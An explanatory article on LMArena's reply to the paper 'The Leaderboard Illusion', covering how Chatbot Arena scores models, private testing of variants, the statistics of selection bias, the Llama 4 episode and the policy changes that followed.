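# LMArena's reply to "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the policy changes that followed

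## Chatbot Arena, the paper's charges and LMArena's reply

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI language models based on votes by ordinary users. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads two answers without seeing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, has since renamed itself Arena.

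In the spring of 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) accused LMArena of running its ranking in ways that favoured a few large companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. LMArena replied that several of the paper's facts and statistics were wrong, and promised some changes. It also defended the practice the paper objected to most, pre-release testing, in which a company enters an unreleased model under an anonymous label and learns privately how it scored.

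### How votes become a score

One comparison between two anonymous answers is a battle. The obvious way to rank models would be to count the share of battles each one wins, but then a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo, the rating system from chess. It later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that infers every competitor's strength at once from the results of paired contests. Each model i gets a positive number π_i for its strength, and the chance that it beats model j is

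P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

If models A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 6/(6+2), or 75%, and B beats C with probability 2/(2+1), or about 67%. The formula also gives the probability that A beats C (6/7, or about 86%), even if the two have never been compared directly.

Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so a program finds the set of strengths that would make users' actual votes most probable. It then converts each strength to an Arena score, on a scale like that of chess ratings. On the chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A would score about 191 points higher than B. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%, which takes thousands of votes to distinguish from an even match.

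Because a score is estimated from a finite number of votes, it has a confidence interval. A score of 1,100 with a 95% interval of ±20 means, roughly, that the votes so far are consistent with a true score between 1,080 and 1,120. More exactly, if LMArena repeatedly collected the same number of new votes and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Quadrupling the votes roughly halves the width of the interval. When two models' intervals overlap a good deal, their order on the leaderboard may be due to chance.

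This scoring method works only under certain conditions, and Singh and colleagues built much of their case on them. The battles behind a score have to be a fair sample of how the model performs. A model's strength against one opponent has to carry over to others, which requires users to keep making roughly the same kinds of request. A chain of battles also has to link every model to every other, because two groups with no battles between them can't be placed on a common scale.

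### Why a high place was worth having

By early 2025 investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). He was himself suspicious of the ranking because it put the model he used every day in 20th place. More than a million people a month visited the site, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. Hemmadi recalled in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* (2025) that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek began climbing the leaderboard a few days before their performance set off a stock-market scare in January 2025.

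A Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it on the 21st. Singh and colleagues doubted that anyone could develop models that fast, and saw the quick turnover as a sign that providers (the companies and laboratories that submit models) were testing several versions at once.

### The four charges

Singh and colleagues' first charge was that LMArena let a handful of providers test many variants of a model privately, publish the score of the one they liked and drop the rest. They counted 27 variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. The best of several noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, so publishing it alone overstates the model's strength. This is selection bias, and it violates the fair-sample condition above.

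The second charge was that providers had unequal access to data. A provider whose models appear in more battles sees more of what users ask, and "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. The paper distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, which their makers release more fully under open licences. Both received much less data than proprietary models.

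Third, "The Leaderboard Illusion" argued that developers benefit from having this data. It compared three versions of a small model trained with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Versions trained with more of it did better on a test set drawn from the site's prompts, but not on a general knowledge test.

Finally, "The Leaderboard Illusion" charged that LMArena had stopped showing most models in battles without telling anyone, and had done this more often to open models than to proprietary ones. It called these models "silently deprecated". Such a model's score rests on old battles, so it may no longer be comparable with newer scores if users' questions have changed since. If enough models are removed, the battles may also no longer link all the models, which is necessary to score them on the same scale.

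### What the charges rest on

Singh and colleagues say their evidence consists of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Sara Hooker, the senior author and then head of Cohere Labs, gave the figure as 2.8 million on LinkedIn, according to the news site The Decoder. The total combines data from very different sources.

Nearly all the battles come from records that LMArena had made public, about 1.9 million without the users' prompts and 100,000 with them. Another 43,000 come from non-public data. These records run from April 2023 to January 2025. A separate source, the history of the leaderboard's updates, covers January 2024 to April 2025 and lists scores, licences and battle counts. The authors also had the prompts that Cohere's models received through the site from November 2024 to April 2025, including about 197,000 single-turn conversations.

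LMArena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so that data could not reveal private testing. To detect it, the authors scraped about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked anonymous models who had made them, and if a model's answers kept naming the same company, they credited the model to that company. They concede that this method is approximate, and they published their list of code names so that providers could correct it. They also concede that the scrape coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so the counts may be low for other companies without a launch in those months.

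The charge that drew the most attention rests on the least data, a few thousand battles over three months and the models' own answers about their identity. The count may still be right, but the charges about data shares and model retirement rest on a much longer record, most of which outsiders can check.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also includes simulations and a small live experiment. In March 2025 the researchers submitted private variants of Cohere's models to see how far the scores would differ. They submitted one variant twice without telling LMArena.

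They ended with five recommendations, which they called urgent:

1. Publish every score permanently once a provider has submitted a model, including the scores of private variants.
2. Set a public limit on private variants per provider, for example three at a time.
3. Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models in equal proportion, for example the lowest-scoring 30% of each group.
4. Choose which models meet by a rule that LMArena's own researchers had proposed in 2024, which favours the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most.
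5. Publish a full list of the models that have left the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" expands on the fifth item in its longer closing discussion, which calls on LMArena to disclose, perhaps every quarter, all tested models and how often each one appeared.

### The two parties

Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others came from Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the University of Waterloo, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, where Hemmadi found its newest model at the time, Command A, in 19th place. One of the company's founders had already said that the ranking does not show whether a model suits business customers.

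"The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses the five models or model families that some of its authors had submitted since March 2024, and explains that the study grew out of that experience. A reader may still reasonably suspect that a team whose models ranked near the top would have been slower to start such an audit.

LMArena had interests too. Chatbot Arena came out of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and ran for two years as a volunteer project before becoming a for-profit startup in April 2025, the month the paper came out. A company whose product is a ranking needs people to trust the ranking, and it needs the big AI companies to keep submitting models, which gives it some reason to keep them happy. Singh and colleagues thought some of the problems had built up gradually through a series of design choices and concessions to large providers, and they did not allege a plot.

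### From the first inquiry to publication

The dispute began in private after Cohere's researchers submitted a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticed that it seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. They asked LMArena about it in November, and during those talks they learned that some providers were testing several variants privately. In December LMArena published a description of its policy and committed to sampling models consistently. The researchers believe their questions partly prompted the publication. They continued to see what looked like unequal treatment and began collecting data in January.

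Meta released Llama 4 early in April 2025, before "The Leaderboard Illusion" came out. The version that had placed near the top of Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta released to the public. Meta acknowledged that it had tuned the first version for the ranking, The Decoder reported, and the public version did much worse when it was entered. When the paper came out, its readers had just seen a company do something very similar to what it described.

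Singh and colleagues sent LMArena their recommendations before publication and posted the paper on 29 April. By the next day LMArena had replied twice on X. It objected to "factual errors and misleading statements", denied treating any provider unfairly, and said it tries to meet every testing request it has capacity for. It later published a longer reply on its website. Singh and colleagues corrected their figures for Google's private tests soon after publication. They also answered LMArena in a separate document, and posted a revised version of the paper on 12 May.

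NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* for its 2025 meeting. The abstract of the conference version no longer names any company. It describes Meta as "one provider" whose released model took second place, and Google and OpenAI as "the top two providers". The earlier abstract reported the largest training gain "on the arena distribution". The new one reports it on a specific test set called ArenaHard, which is more exact and meets part of an objection LMArena had raised. The substance hardly changed, and Singh and colleagues present the same four findings in their conference slides.

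### The form and tone of the reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* opens with thanks and three promises it calls preliminary. LMArena would state explicitly in its policy that every provider may test multiple variants before release, within the system's limits. It would mark retired models and explain more clearly how it retires them. And if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 votes cast after the release.

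The second promise is close to the fifth recommendation in "The Leaderboard Illusion". None of the three promises limits the number of variants or commits LMArena to publishing the scores of variants that a provider drops.

Most of the reply is a list of six statements labelled "Claim", each followed by one or more labelled "Truth". Two of the claims are about who could test models before release, and two are about how far testing can move a score. The other two are about the open models' share of the leaderboard and the gain from training on its data. The list omits the charge of silent retirement, which LMArena answers only with the promise. After the list, LMArena clarifies that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. It says this point is not a factual disagreement.

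Much of the dispute was about facts, but the labels make all of it look that way. Under "Truth", LMArena also says that Chatbot Arena helps providers find their best models, "and that is a good thing", which is an opinion about what a ranking is for.

Both sides mixed courtesy with sharp criticism. "The Leaderboard Illusion" praised the work behind Chatbot Arena, but called the big laboratories' apparent gaming of it "a new low for the AI research field". Willison found the paper "quite a salty" one. Hooker wrote on LinkedIn that the ranking's "outsized influence demands scientific integrity". LMArena called the paper a "writeup" in the title of its reply and said that it contained "several incorrect claims", but also described its talks with the authors as productive and said that the two sides were working together to amend the claims.

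Willison, who had no stake in either side, was disappointed with LMArena's first answer on X. LMArena said it publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. Willison thought this missed the point, since the provider can see all the private scores before choosing which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its maker had tried and the scores of the ones it didn't release.

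## Was pre-release testing open to every provider?

LMArena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes, public or private, as long as the site has the capacity. If so, choosing the best of several private scores would at least be fair between companies. Large laboratories submit more, LMArena said, because they develop more models. The rules had been public since 1 March 2024. LMArena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so no model loses its place on the leaderboard to a variant that its maker has dropped.

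This defence has considerable merit. A company often finishes training with several candidate versions, each better at something different, and has to release one. Votes from real users are a sensible way to choose, and the users get an early look at new models and probably a better final product. Singh and colleagues themselves wrote that there are valid reasons for private testing, and they asked for a limit rather than a ban. LMArena did not hide the practice either. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) advertised more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

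LMArena and "The Leaderboard Illusion" disagree about whether providers outside a small group knew they could test many variants at once, and whether LMArena would have let them.

### What the published rules said

"The Leaderboard Illusion" said that Chatbot Arena had an "unstated policy" of letting select providers test many submissions in parallel. LMArena replied that it had no secret or unstated policy and pointed to the March 2024 rules.

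Those rules are still online in a version updated on 31 May 2024. LMSYS (2024), the university collaboration that Chatbot Arena grew out of, wrote that the site adds an unreleased model under an anonymous label and keeps it in battles until its rating settles or the provider withdraws it. The provider then privately receives the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and the site removes the model. The policy also limits the public leaderboard to models that outsiders can use.

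Together, these rules already let a company test a model, look at the score and drop the model without leaving a public trace. A careful reader could have worked that out in 2024, so LMArena is right that much of what "The Leaderboard Illusion" objected to was public.

However, the policy describes the testing of "an unreleased model" and has no rule on how many variants a provider may test at once. In the same document, LMSYS called its way of choosing new models "rather ad-hoc" and based on what seemed to interest the community, which is hard to reconcile with a standing right for anyone to submit as many as they like. LMArena came close to admitting that the policy hadn't stated this right when it promised to state it explicitly in future.

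LMArena also seems not to have followed one of the 2024 rules. LMSYS had said it would release data even for models that never reached the leaderboard, labelling them "anonymous", but LMArena left those models' battles out of the data it published. Outsiders could have used them to see roughly how much private testing was going on, though not which providers were doing it.

LMArena's reply is mostly about whether the rule on pre-release testing existed, not whether providers knew about it or used it equally. The best evidence on whether they knew is Cohere's own experience. Its researchers hadn't learned from the published policy that they could ask for private testing, and found out only by writing to LMArena, eight months after their first models joined the leaderboard. When Cohere submitted private variants in early 2025, LMArena ran them.

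### Who tested how many variants

The evidence on use comes from the authors' scrape of the live site between January and March 2025. After asking about a model's identity, their script asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. (LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have disturbed the rankings.) The researchers also collected about 500 battles from the separate leaderboard for vision models, which answer questions about images. For some of the main providers, Singh and colleagues report these numbers:

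| Provider | Private variants, main leaderboard | Further private variants, vision leaderboard | Public models seen in the same months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Nvidia had two private variants, and Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each.

Asking a model who made it is a crude method. A model labelled "raspberry" usually declined to answer and named Amazon only three times. Some of LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass a user's prompt on to another model, identified themselves as Google or OpenAI models, so the researchers had to reassign them by their labels. Another 14 models never gave a usable answer. Seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from only one to four answers each. Because anyone can download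 Llama's weights, another developer's model built on Llama might also name Meta.

These uncertainties don't change the comparison much. Without the seven doubtful models, Meta still has 20 on the main leaderboard, twice Google's count. If all 14 unidentified models belonged to OpenAI, its total would be 17, against 43 for Meta. LMArena knows who submitted every model, and its reply disputes several of the paper's other numbers but not its count of 27 for Meta.

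The table fits less well with LMArena's explanation that big laboratories test more because they build more. Anthropic and OpenAI are big laboratories, but the scrape found only three private variants between them. LMArena could fairly answer that the relevant number is how many models a company develops rather than how many it displays publicly, and that Meta was about to launch Llama 4. Even so, a company's willingness to test private variants on the Arena seems to have mattered more than its size.

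The numbers also fit poorly with some of the claims in "The Leaderboard Illusion". Its introduction lists OpenAI among the companies that benefited most from extensive private testing, but its appendix attributes half as many private variants to OpenAI as to Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that LMArena had told only certain providers about private testing. That may be true, but academic laboratories may also have had fewer variants to test. Singh and colleagues also write that only a few preferred providers "were allowed" to test many variants, but they name no provider that asked and was refused.

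Limited testing capacity is a better argument in favor of "The Leaderboard Illusion". If LMArena had run little more than 300 pre-release tests since 2023, Meta's 43 within a few months were about a seventh of them. LMArena offers testing to everyone "as long as we have capacity for it", but doesn't explain how it divides capacity when there isn't enough.

### Cohere's nine tests

LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by writing that it had helped Cohere test nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI". The main text of "The Leaderboard Illusion" puts Cohere's total at four.

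Most of the gap probably comes from what each side counted. The four were on the main leaderboard, while LMArena's nine include vision models, of which the paper's appendix lists two. LMArena also counted up to the time of its reply, about a month after the scrape ended. The scrape may have missed some vision tests, since the paper's live experiment used two copies of one Cohere vision model and two versions of another. LMArena didn't list the nine, so the two counts can't be matched exactly.

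Singh and colleagues say that the four were part of their experiments on private testing and that Cohere had never submitted a private variant before. The nine tests are therefore decent evidence that LMArena would accept variants from a mid-sized company, but poor evidence that such companies had already been using the option. The comparison with xAI and OpenAI also leaves out Meta, which had tested nearly five times as many variants as Cohere by Singh and colleagues' count.

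### Llama 4 and the rule on public models

LMArena wrote in its reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The unreleased version of Llama 4 that had placed near the top a few weeks earlier was an exception.

LMArena blamed Meta in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of the policy didn't match what LMArena expected from providers. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public inspection, added the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick to the Arena, and promised to tighten its rules.

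The misreading is understandable. The May 2024 policy sets out which models may appear on the leaderboard, but it has no step for a provider to confirm, or for LMArena to check, that the model in the battles is the one the public will get.

Releasing a different model from the one tested is a separate problem from testing many variants. A company could do it after testing only one version, and a rule against it would still let a company test 27 versions and release the winner.

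### How the rules changed

By mid-2025, LMArena had kept its promise about multiple variants. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from that period repeats the 2024 procedure almost word for word and explicitly adds that providers "are all allowed to test multiple variants" before release, subject to the system's constraints. But the same revision weakened LMSYS's earlier commitment to release data on models that never reached the leaderboard, changing "will" to "may".

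The answer to Llama 4 is more detailed. The policy dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a provider show a score on the leaderboard before a model's official release, on several conditions:

- Users must be able to chat with the model directly on the site.
- The provider must announce publicly that general release will follow within two weeks of the score.
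- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It must keep the model available to LMArena for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs, LMArena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the model again. Under these terms, Meta would have had to make a false written statement to get its customised Llama 4 ranked this way. LMArena requires the written confirmation only for this early-release route. When a model is tested anonymously and then released in the ordinary way, LMArena relies on new votes and marks the score as preliminary until it has enough of them.

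The 2026 policy also forbids pausing or stopping the test of a public model once it has begun, and LMArena will publish the score whatever it is. This meets the first recommendation in "The Leaderboard Illusion", but only for public models. A provider can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time and keep the result to itself.

The text in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps all of this except the word "all" in the sentence about multiple variants, which now says only that providers "are allowed" to test them. The change looks like copy-editing, since LMArena also fixed a grammatical slip in that sentence, but it removed the explicit promise of equal treatment.

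None of these four versions, from May 2024 to October 2026, caps the number of variants per provider, stops a provider from withdrawing an unreleased model, or requires anyone to disclose how many variants came before the one on the leaderboard. The closest thing to a limit is a 2026 rule that every battle must include at least one public model and that at least a fifth of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models can therefore fill at most 40% of the places in battles, but the rule doesn't stop one company from taking most of those places.

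### The paid service

In 2024, LMSYS wrote that Chatbot Arena was funded entirely by gifts of money, cloud credits and free access to models. When the project became a company in April 2025, LMArena admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but said AI companies wanted neutral evaluation services that would speed up their development.

LMArena began selling an evaluation service, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed evaluations based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback, and guaranteed delivery dates. The analysis firm Sacra says laboratories can use the service to test versions of a model before release.

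The Next Web (2026) reported that LMArena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $30 million by December 2025. The company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription.

In its launch announcement, LMArena promised to keep the public leaderboard free and to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. It also promised the same method and no preferential treatment for models "awaiting release", but it did not promise the same price. Open-weight developers and nonprofit institutions get "flexible pricing", and neither the announcement nor the 2026 policies make clear whether a provider can still test unreleased variants without paying.

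If providers can't test without paying, then pre-release testing is now open only to those that can afford it, and a university group with money for two variants will be competing with companies that can pay for forty. Guaranteed delivery dates probably also put paying customers ahead when capacity runs short. Because customers pay by use, LMArena now has a financial reason, which it didn't have in 2024, not to cap the number of variants.

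## How much does private testing raise a score?

A provider that tests many variants and releases the one with the best score can gain from lucky votes or from finding a variant that voters prefer. New votes gradually remove the gain from luck but not the gain from preference. Singh and colleagues first estimated the total gain at about 100 points and LMArena estimated it at about 11, largely because LMArena counted only the gain from luck.

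### Why the best of several scores is too high

Identical copies of a model get slightly different scores because different users judge each copy on different prompts, so the highest score is, on average, too high.

Singh and colleagues write this as an inequality. If β̂ₖ is the estimated strength of variant k, N is the number of variants, and E means the average over many repetitions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ], for N ≥ 2

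Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. If the scores are independent, the probability that all N scores are at most x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best of the N scores is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed any given level, so its average is higher.

If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 50 about 2.25. LMArena accepts the principle but says the effect is tiny and soon disappears.

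### The simulation and LMArena's objections

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew that many scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and kept the highest. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. With ten variants, the highest score averaged about 100 points above 1,200.

LMArena correctly objected that the spread of the bell curve was arbitrary and that it determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten draws implies a standard deviation of about 65. With a standard deviation of 10, the gain would have been 15 points. In describing the simulation, Singh and colleagues give the centre of the curve but not its spread.

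LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation never fits a Bradley-Terry model and that it mixes real differences between variants with noise in their scores. LMArena could have put the second point more strongly, because Singh and colleagues describe the numbers they drew as the variants' true scores, which means their simulation contains no noise. The best of the ten variants really is 100 points better than average, so the result isn't an example of the inequality, which is about gains from luck.

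LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real Chatbot Arena data, in which it calculated Bradley-Terry scores for identical copies of a model. After 3,000 votes, the best of 50 copies scored about 11 points too high. In its technical note, LMArena calls this "an order of magnitude less than claimed", though it misquotes the claim as 100 points for 20 variants instead of 100 points for ten. But identical copies have no real differences, so LMArena's simulation leaves out the gain from choosing a better variant, which is the part Singh and colleagues had simulated.

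In the revised version of their paper, Singh and colleagues derived the noise from the Bradley-Terry model and treated identical and different variants separately. They estimate a gain of about 50 points for 20 different variants, but the summary of findings in the same version still gives about 100 points for ten. Both figures can't be right for the same bell curve, since the best of 20 draws is higher on average than the best of ten. The abstract of the later conference version gives no figure in points.

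### How much of the gain is luck

The revised version includes a formula for the noise in a score. If a model has fought n battles against evenly matched opponents, with no ties, the standard error of its score (the standard deviation due to chance) is

(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n points

After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is 6.3 points. The highest score among 50 identical variants is too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or about 14 points. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. These are rough approximations that neither side published, and they assume that old and new votes count equally.

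| Identical variants tested | Overestimate after 3,000 votes | With 2,000 fresh votes added | With 10,000 fresh votes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 3.3 |

Singh and colleagues estimate that luck alone raises the best score among 50 identical variants by 17.7 points. They multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is accurate only when N is extremely large. Here it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25, and using 2.25 would lower their estimate to about 14 points. LMArena's estimate of 11 points may be lower still because real battles can end in ties, which make scores less noisy. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on the effect of luck, and LMArena is right that this effect is far below 100 points.

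They also agree on how the overestimate changes. In Singh and colleagues' formula it is proportional to √(ln N / n), where N is the number of variants and n is the number of votes, so it grows very slowly with N and halves when n quadruples. LMArena assumes at least 3,000 votes in its note, but said in its reply that it had been announcing privately tested models after 2,000, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the best of 50 copies would score about 17 points too high. Arena's April 2026 policy sets the minimum at 1,000 votes, though models typically get more, according to the policy. At 1,000 votes, the overestimate would be about 25 points.

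LMArena also says in its reply that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive. It does, but not that quickly if the old votes stay in the calculation. After 2,000 new votes, the 3,000 old ones still make up three fifths of the total, so three fifths of the overestimate remains. Even an overestimate of 11 points, LMArena's own figure, would take about 30,000 new votes to fall below one point.

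Counting only the fresh votes would remove the overestimate immediately, because those votes were not used to choose the variant. But the score would be less precise with fewer votes. Its 95% confidence interval is about ±15 points with 2,000 votes, compared with ±10 with 5,000.

The table also assumes that the variants' luck is independent, which isn't true of most benchmarks. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used Meta's 27 variants as their reference case for benchmarks with a fixed set of questions. Closely related models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so an easy set helps all of them. Depending on how similar they are, 27 variants may need no more statistical correction than 5 to 19 independent ones. This reduction is probably much smaller on Chatbot Arena because each variant gets its own prompts and voters.

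### How different would the variants have to be?

Because luck is worth at most a couple of dozen points, a gain of 50 or 100 has to come mostly from real differences between variants. This table shows the standard deviation the variants' true scores would need, ignoring noise:

| Variants tested | For a gain of 50 points | For a gain of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 65 |
| 20 | 27 | 54 |
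| 27 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 | 22 | 44 |

If ten variants had a standard deviation of 65 points, the best and worst would typically be about 200 points apart, and the best would beat the worst in 76% of battles. That seems like a large gap between versions of one model that a company is seriously considering releasing. The revised claim, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, requires a gap of about 100 points, which is easier to believe.

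Luck also matters less when the variants really differ, because the strongest one usually wins anyway. Singh and colleagues give the example of 50 variants, each tested for 3,000 votes, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20. They calculate a gain of about 56 points, but without their shortcut the gain is about 47. Roughly 43 of those 47 points are a real advantage over the average variant, and only about four are luck that would disappear with fresh votes.

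### The Aya-Vision experiment

The scores of other companies' private variants weren't public, so Singh and colleagues tested Cohere's own models on the live site in March 2025. They submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that handles images and text, under two labels. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both been serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

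LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, and complained that the paper left out the confidence intervals LMArena had shared. It gave slightly different scores, 1069 (±27) and 1054 ("±18/22", without specifying which number was the upper margin). Those intervals imply a standard error of about 17 points for the difference between the two scores. A gap of 15 or 17 points is therefore about one standard error, and identical copies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

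This supports LMArena's claim that the scores are compatible, but it doesn't refute Singh and colleagues, who knew the copies were identical and argued that a provider could publish the 1069 and drop the other score. Singh, Nan and colleagues still presented the experiment this way in their NeurIPS slides. However, the experiment exaggerates how much luck would affect a normal leaderboard entry, because intervals that wide suggest only about 600 to 1,200 votes per copy. With 3,000 votes each, two copies would typically differ by about seven points.

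The four models in between may not have mattered to the official ranking either. LMArena accounts for confidence intervals when it assigns ranks, so models with different scores can share a rank.

The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B variants is harder to attribute to chance. If their scores were about as noisy as the smaller model's, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. However, Singh and colleagues didn't give the intervals for these scores. They also describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained, so the typical gap may have been smaller.

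Taken at face value, the gap is what one would expect if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 24 points. The revised claim, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, requires a standard deviation of 27, while the original claim, 100 points from ten, requires 65. The gap fits the revised claim much better, but one pair of models is very weak evidence.

### Is a real advantage a distortion?

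The rest of the disagreement is about whether it is a problem when a variant leads because voters really prefer it. Collecting more votes can't resolve this, because the variant would keep its lead however many votes it received.

LMArena thinks that score gains from private testing show the benchmark is working as intended. In a statement on X reported by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". In its reply, it argued that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". This isn't quite right, since choosing between finished variants doesn't improve any of them, though it can mean that users get a better one.

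LMArena also has the stronger argument about terminology. Singh and colleagues write that selection bias "does not vanish" when variants differ, because they compare the released variant with the average of its family. The more usual comparison is with the released variant's own true score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) define the bias this way in *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of 14 benchmarks that didn't include Chatbot Arena. Under their definition, a variant that voters really prefer has an accurate score. They estimate that the top model's score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, because the model that ranks first on noisy scores tends to have been lucky. This happens even if nobody tests in private.

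Singh and colleagues' more serious worry is that companies will fit their models to the leaderboard. A company may choose one of its final candidates because it has a clear lead on Chatbot Arena. This could be harmful because voters may reward things like a chatty tone as well as what makes a model useful.

Suppose 27 variants differ in usefulness with a standard deviation of 10 points on the Arena scale, and independently in tone with a standard deviation of 20. The highest-scoring variant will be about 45 points above average, but only about nine of those points will come from usefulness. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely vary between companies. The customised Llama 4 shows that tone can matter a lot, although Meta tuned that model to appeal to voters and didn't just pick it from a set.

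In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, one company tests many models from a weaker family and releases the best, while another company submits only one model from a stronger family. The first company can rank higher. If its released model is the better of the two, the leaderboard has ranked the models correctly, but anyone who uses it to judge which company builds better models will still get the wrong answer.

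LMArena's defence is therefore strong for users who want a chatbot for the kinds of things people ask on the Arena. It is weaker for investors or researchers who treat leaderboard rank as a measure of general progress. More votes of the same kind won't help them, because new voters probably have much the same tastes as the old ones.

### From "provisional" to "preliminary"

LMArena had promised a "provisional" label for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The label was meant to account for luck in the scores, and LMArena would have removed it after 2,000 new votes.

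On 18 September 2025 LMArena introduced a different label, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A score is now "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, regardless of how many variants the provider tried. It stays preliminary until LMArena has collected "enough fresh votes". Arena's April 2026 policy uses the same wording and doesn't say how many votes are enough.

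Dropping the threshold of ten was an improvement. Ten identical variants already produce about two thirds of the overestimate that 50 do, so the promised label would have missed much of the problem. But the promised label would have shown that a provider had tested more than ten models, while the one LMArena adopted looks the same after one private test as after 40. LMArena also hasn't published the number of votes at which it removes the label, so outsiders can't check whether it uses the same number for every company.

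Neither version of the label specifies whether votes from before the release stay in the score. If they do, the score of a model that was the best of 50 identical variants would still be almost nine points too high when the model reached the promised 2,000 new votes.

Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers how many candidate models they tried, or judge the model they chose on separate data. LMArena can already do the second. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. LMArena's policy doesn't require this for privately tested models.

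## Sampling, retired models and access to user data

LMArena decides how often each model appears in battles and when it stops appearing. Those decisions affect how precise the model's score is and how many user prompts its provider receives. "The Leaderboard Illusion" argued that open models were at a disadvantage in both respects.

### What counts as an open model

LMArena read "The Leaderboard Illusion" as claiming that open-source models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It replied that open models make up 40.9% by its own statistics, and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

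The 8.8% does leave out open-weight models, but "The Leaderboard Illusion", at least in its revised version, presents it as the share of data that went to 41 fully open-source models. The paper sorts models by licence, counting those under Apache 2.0 or MIT as open-source and those with their own licences, such as Llama and Gemma, as open-weight. The 83 open-weight models received another 29.7% and proprietary models received 61.4%, which leaves 8.9% for open-source models (the difference from 8.8% is rounding). The two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models count as "open".

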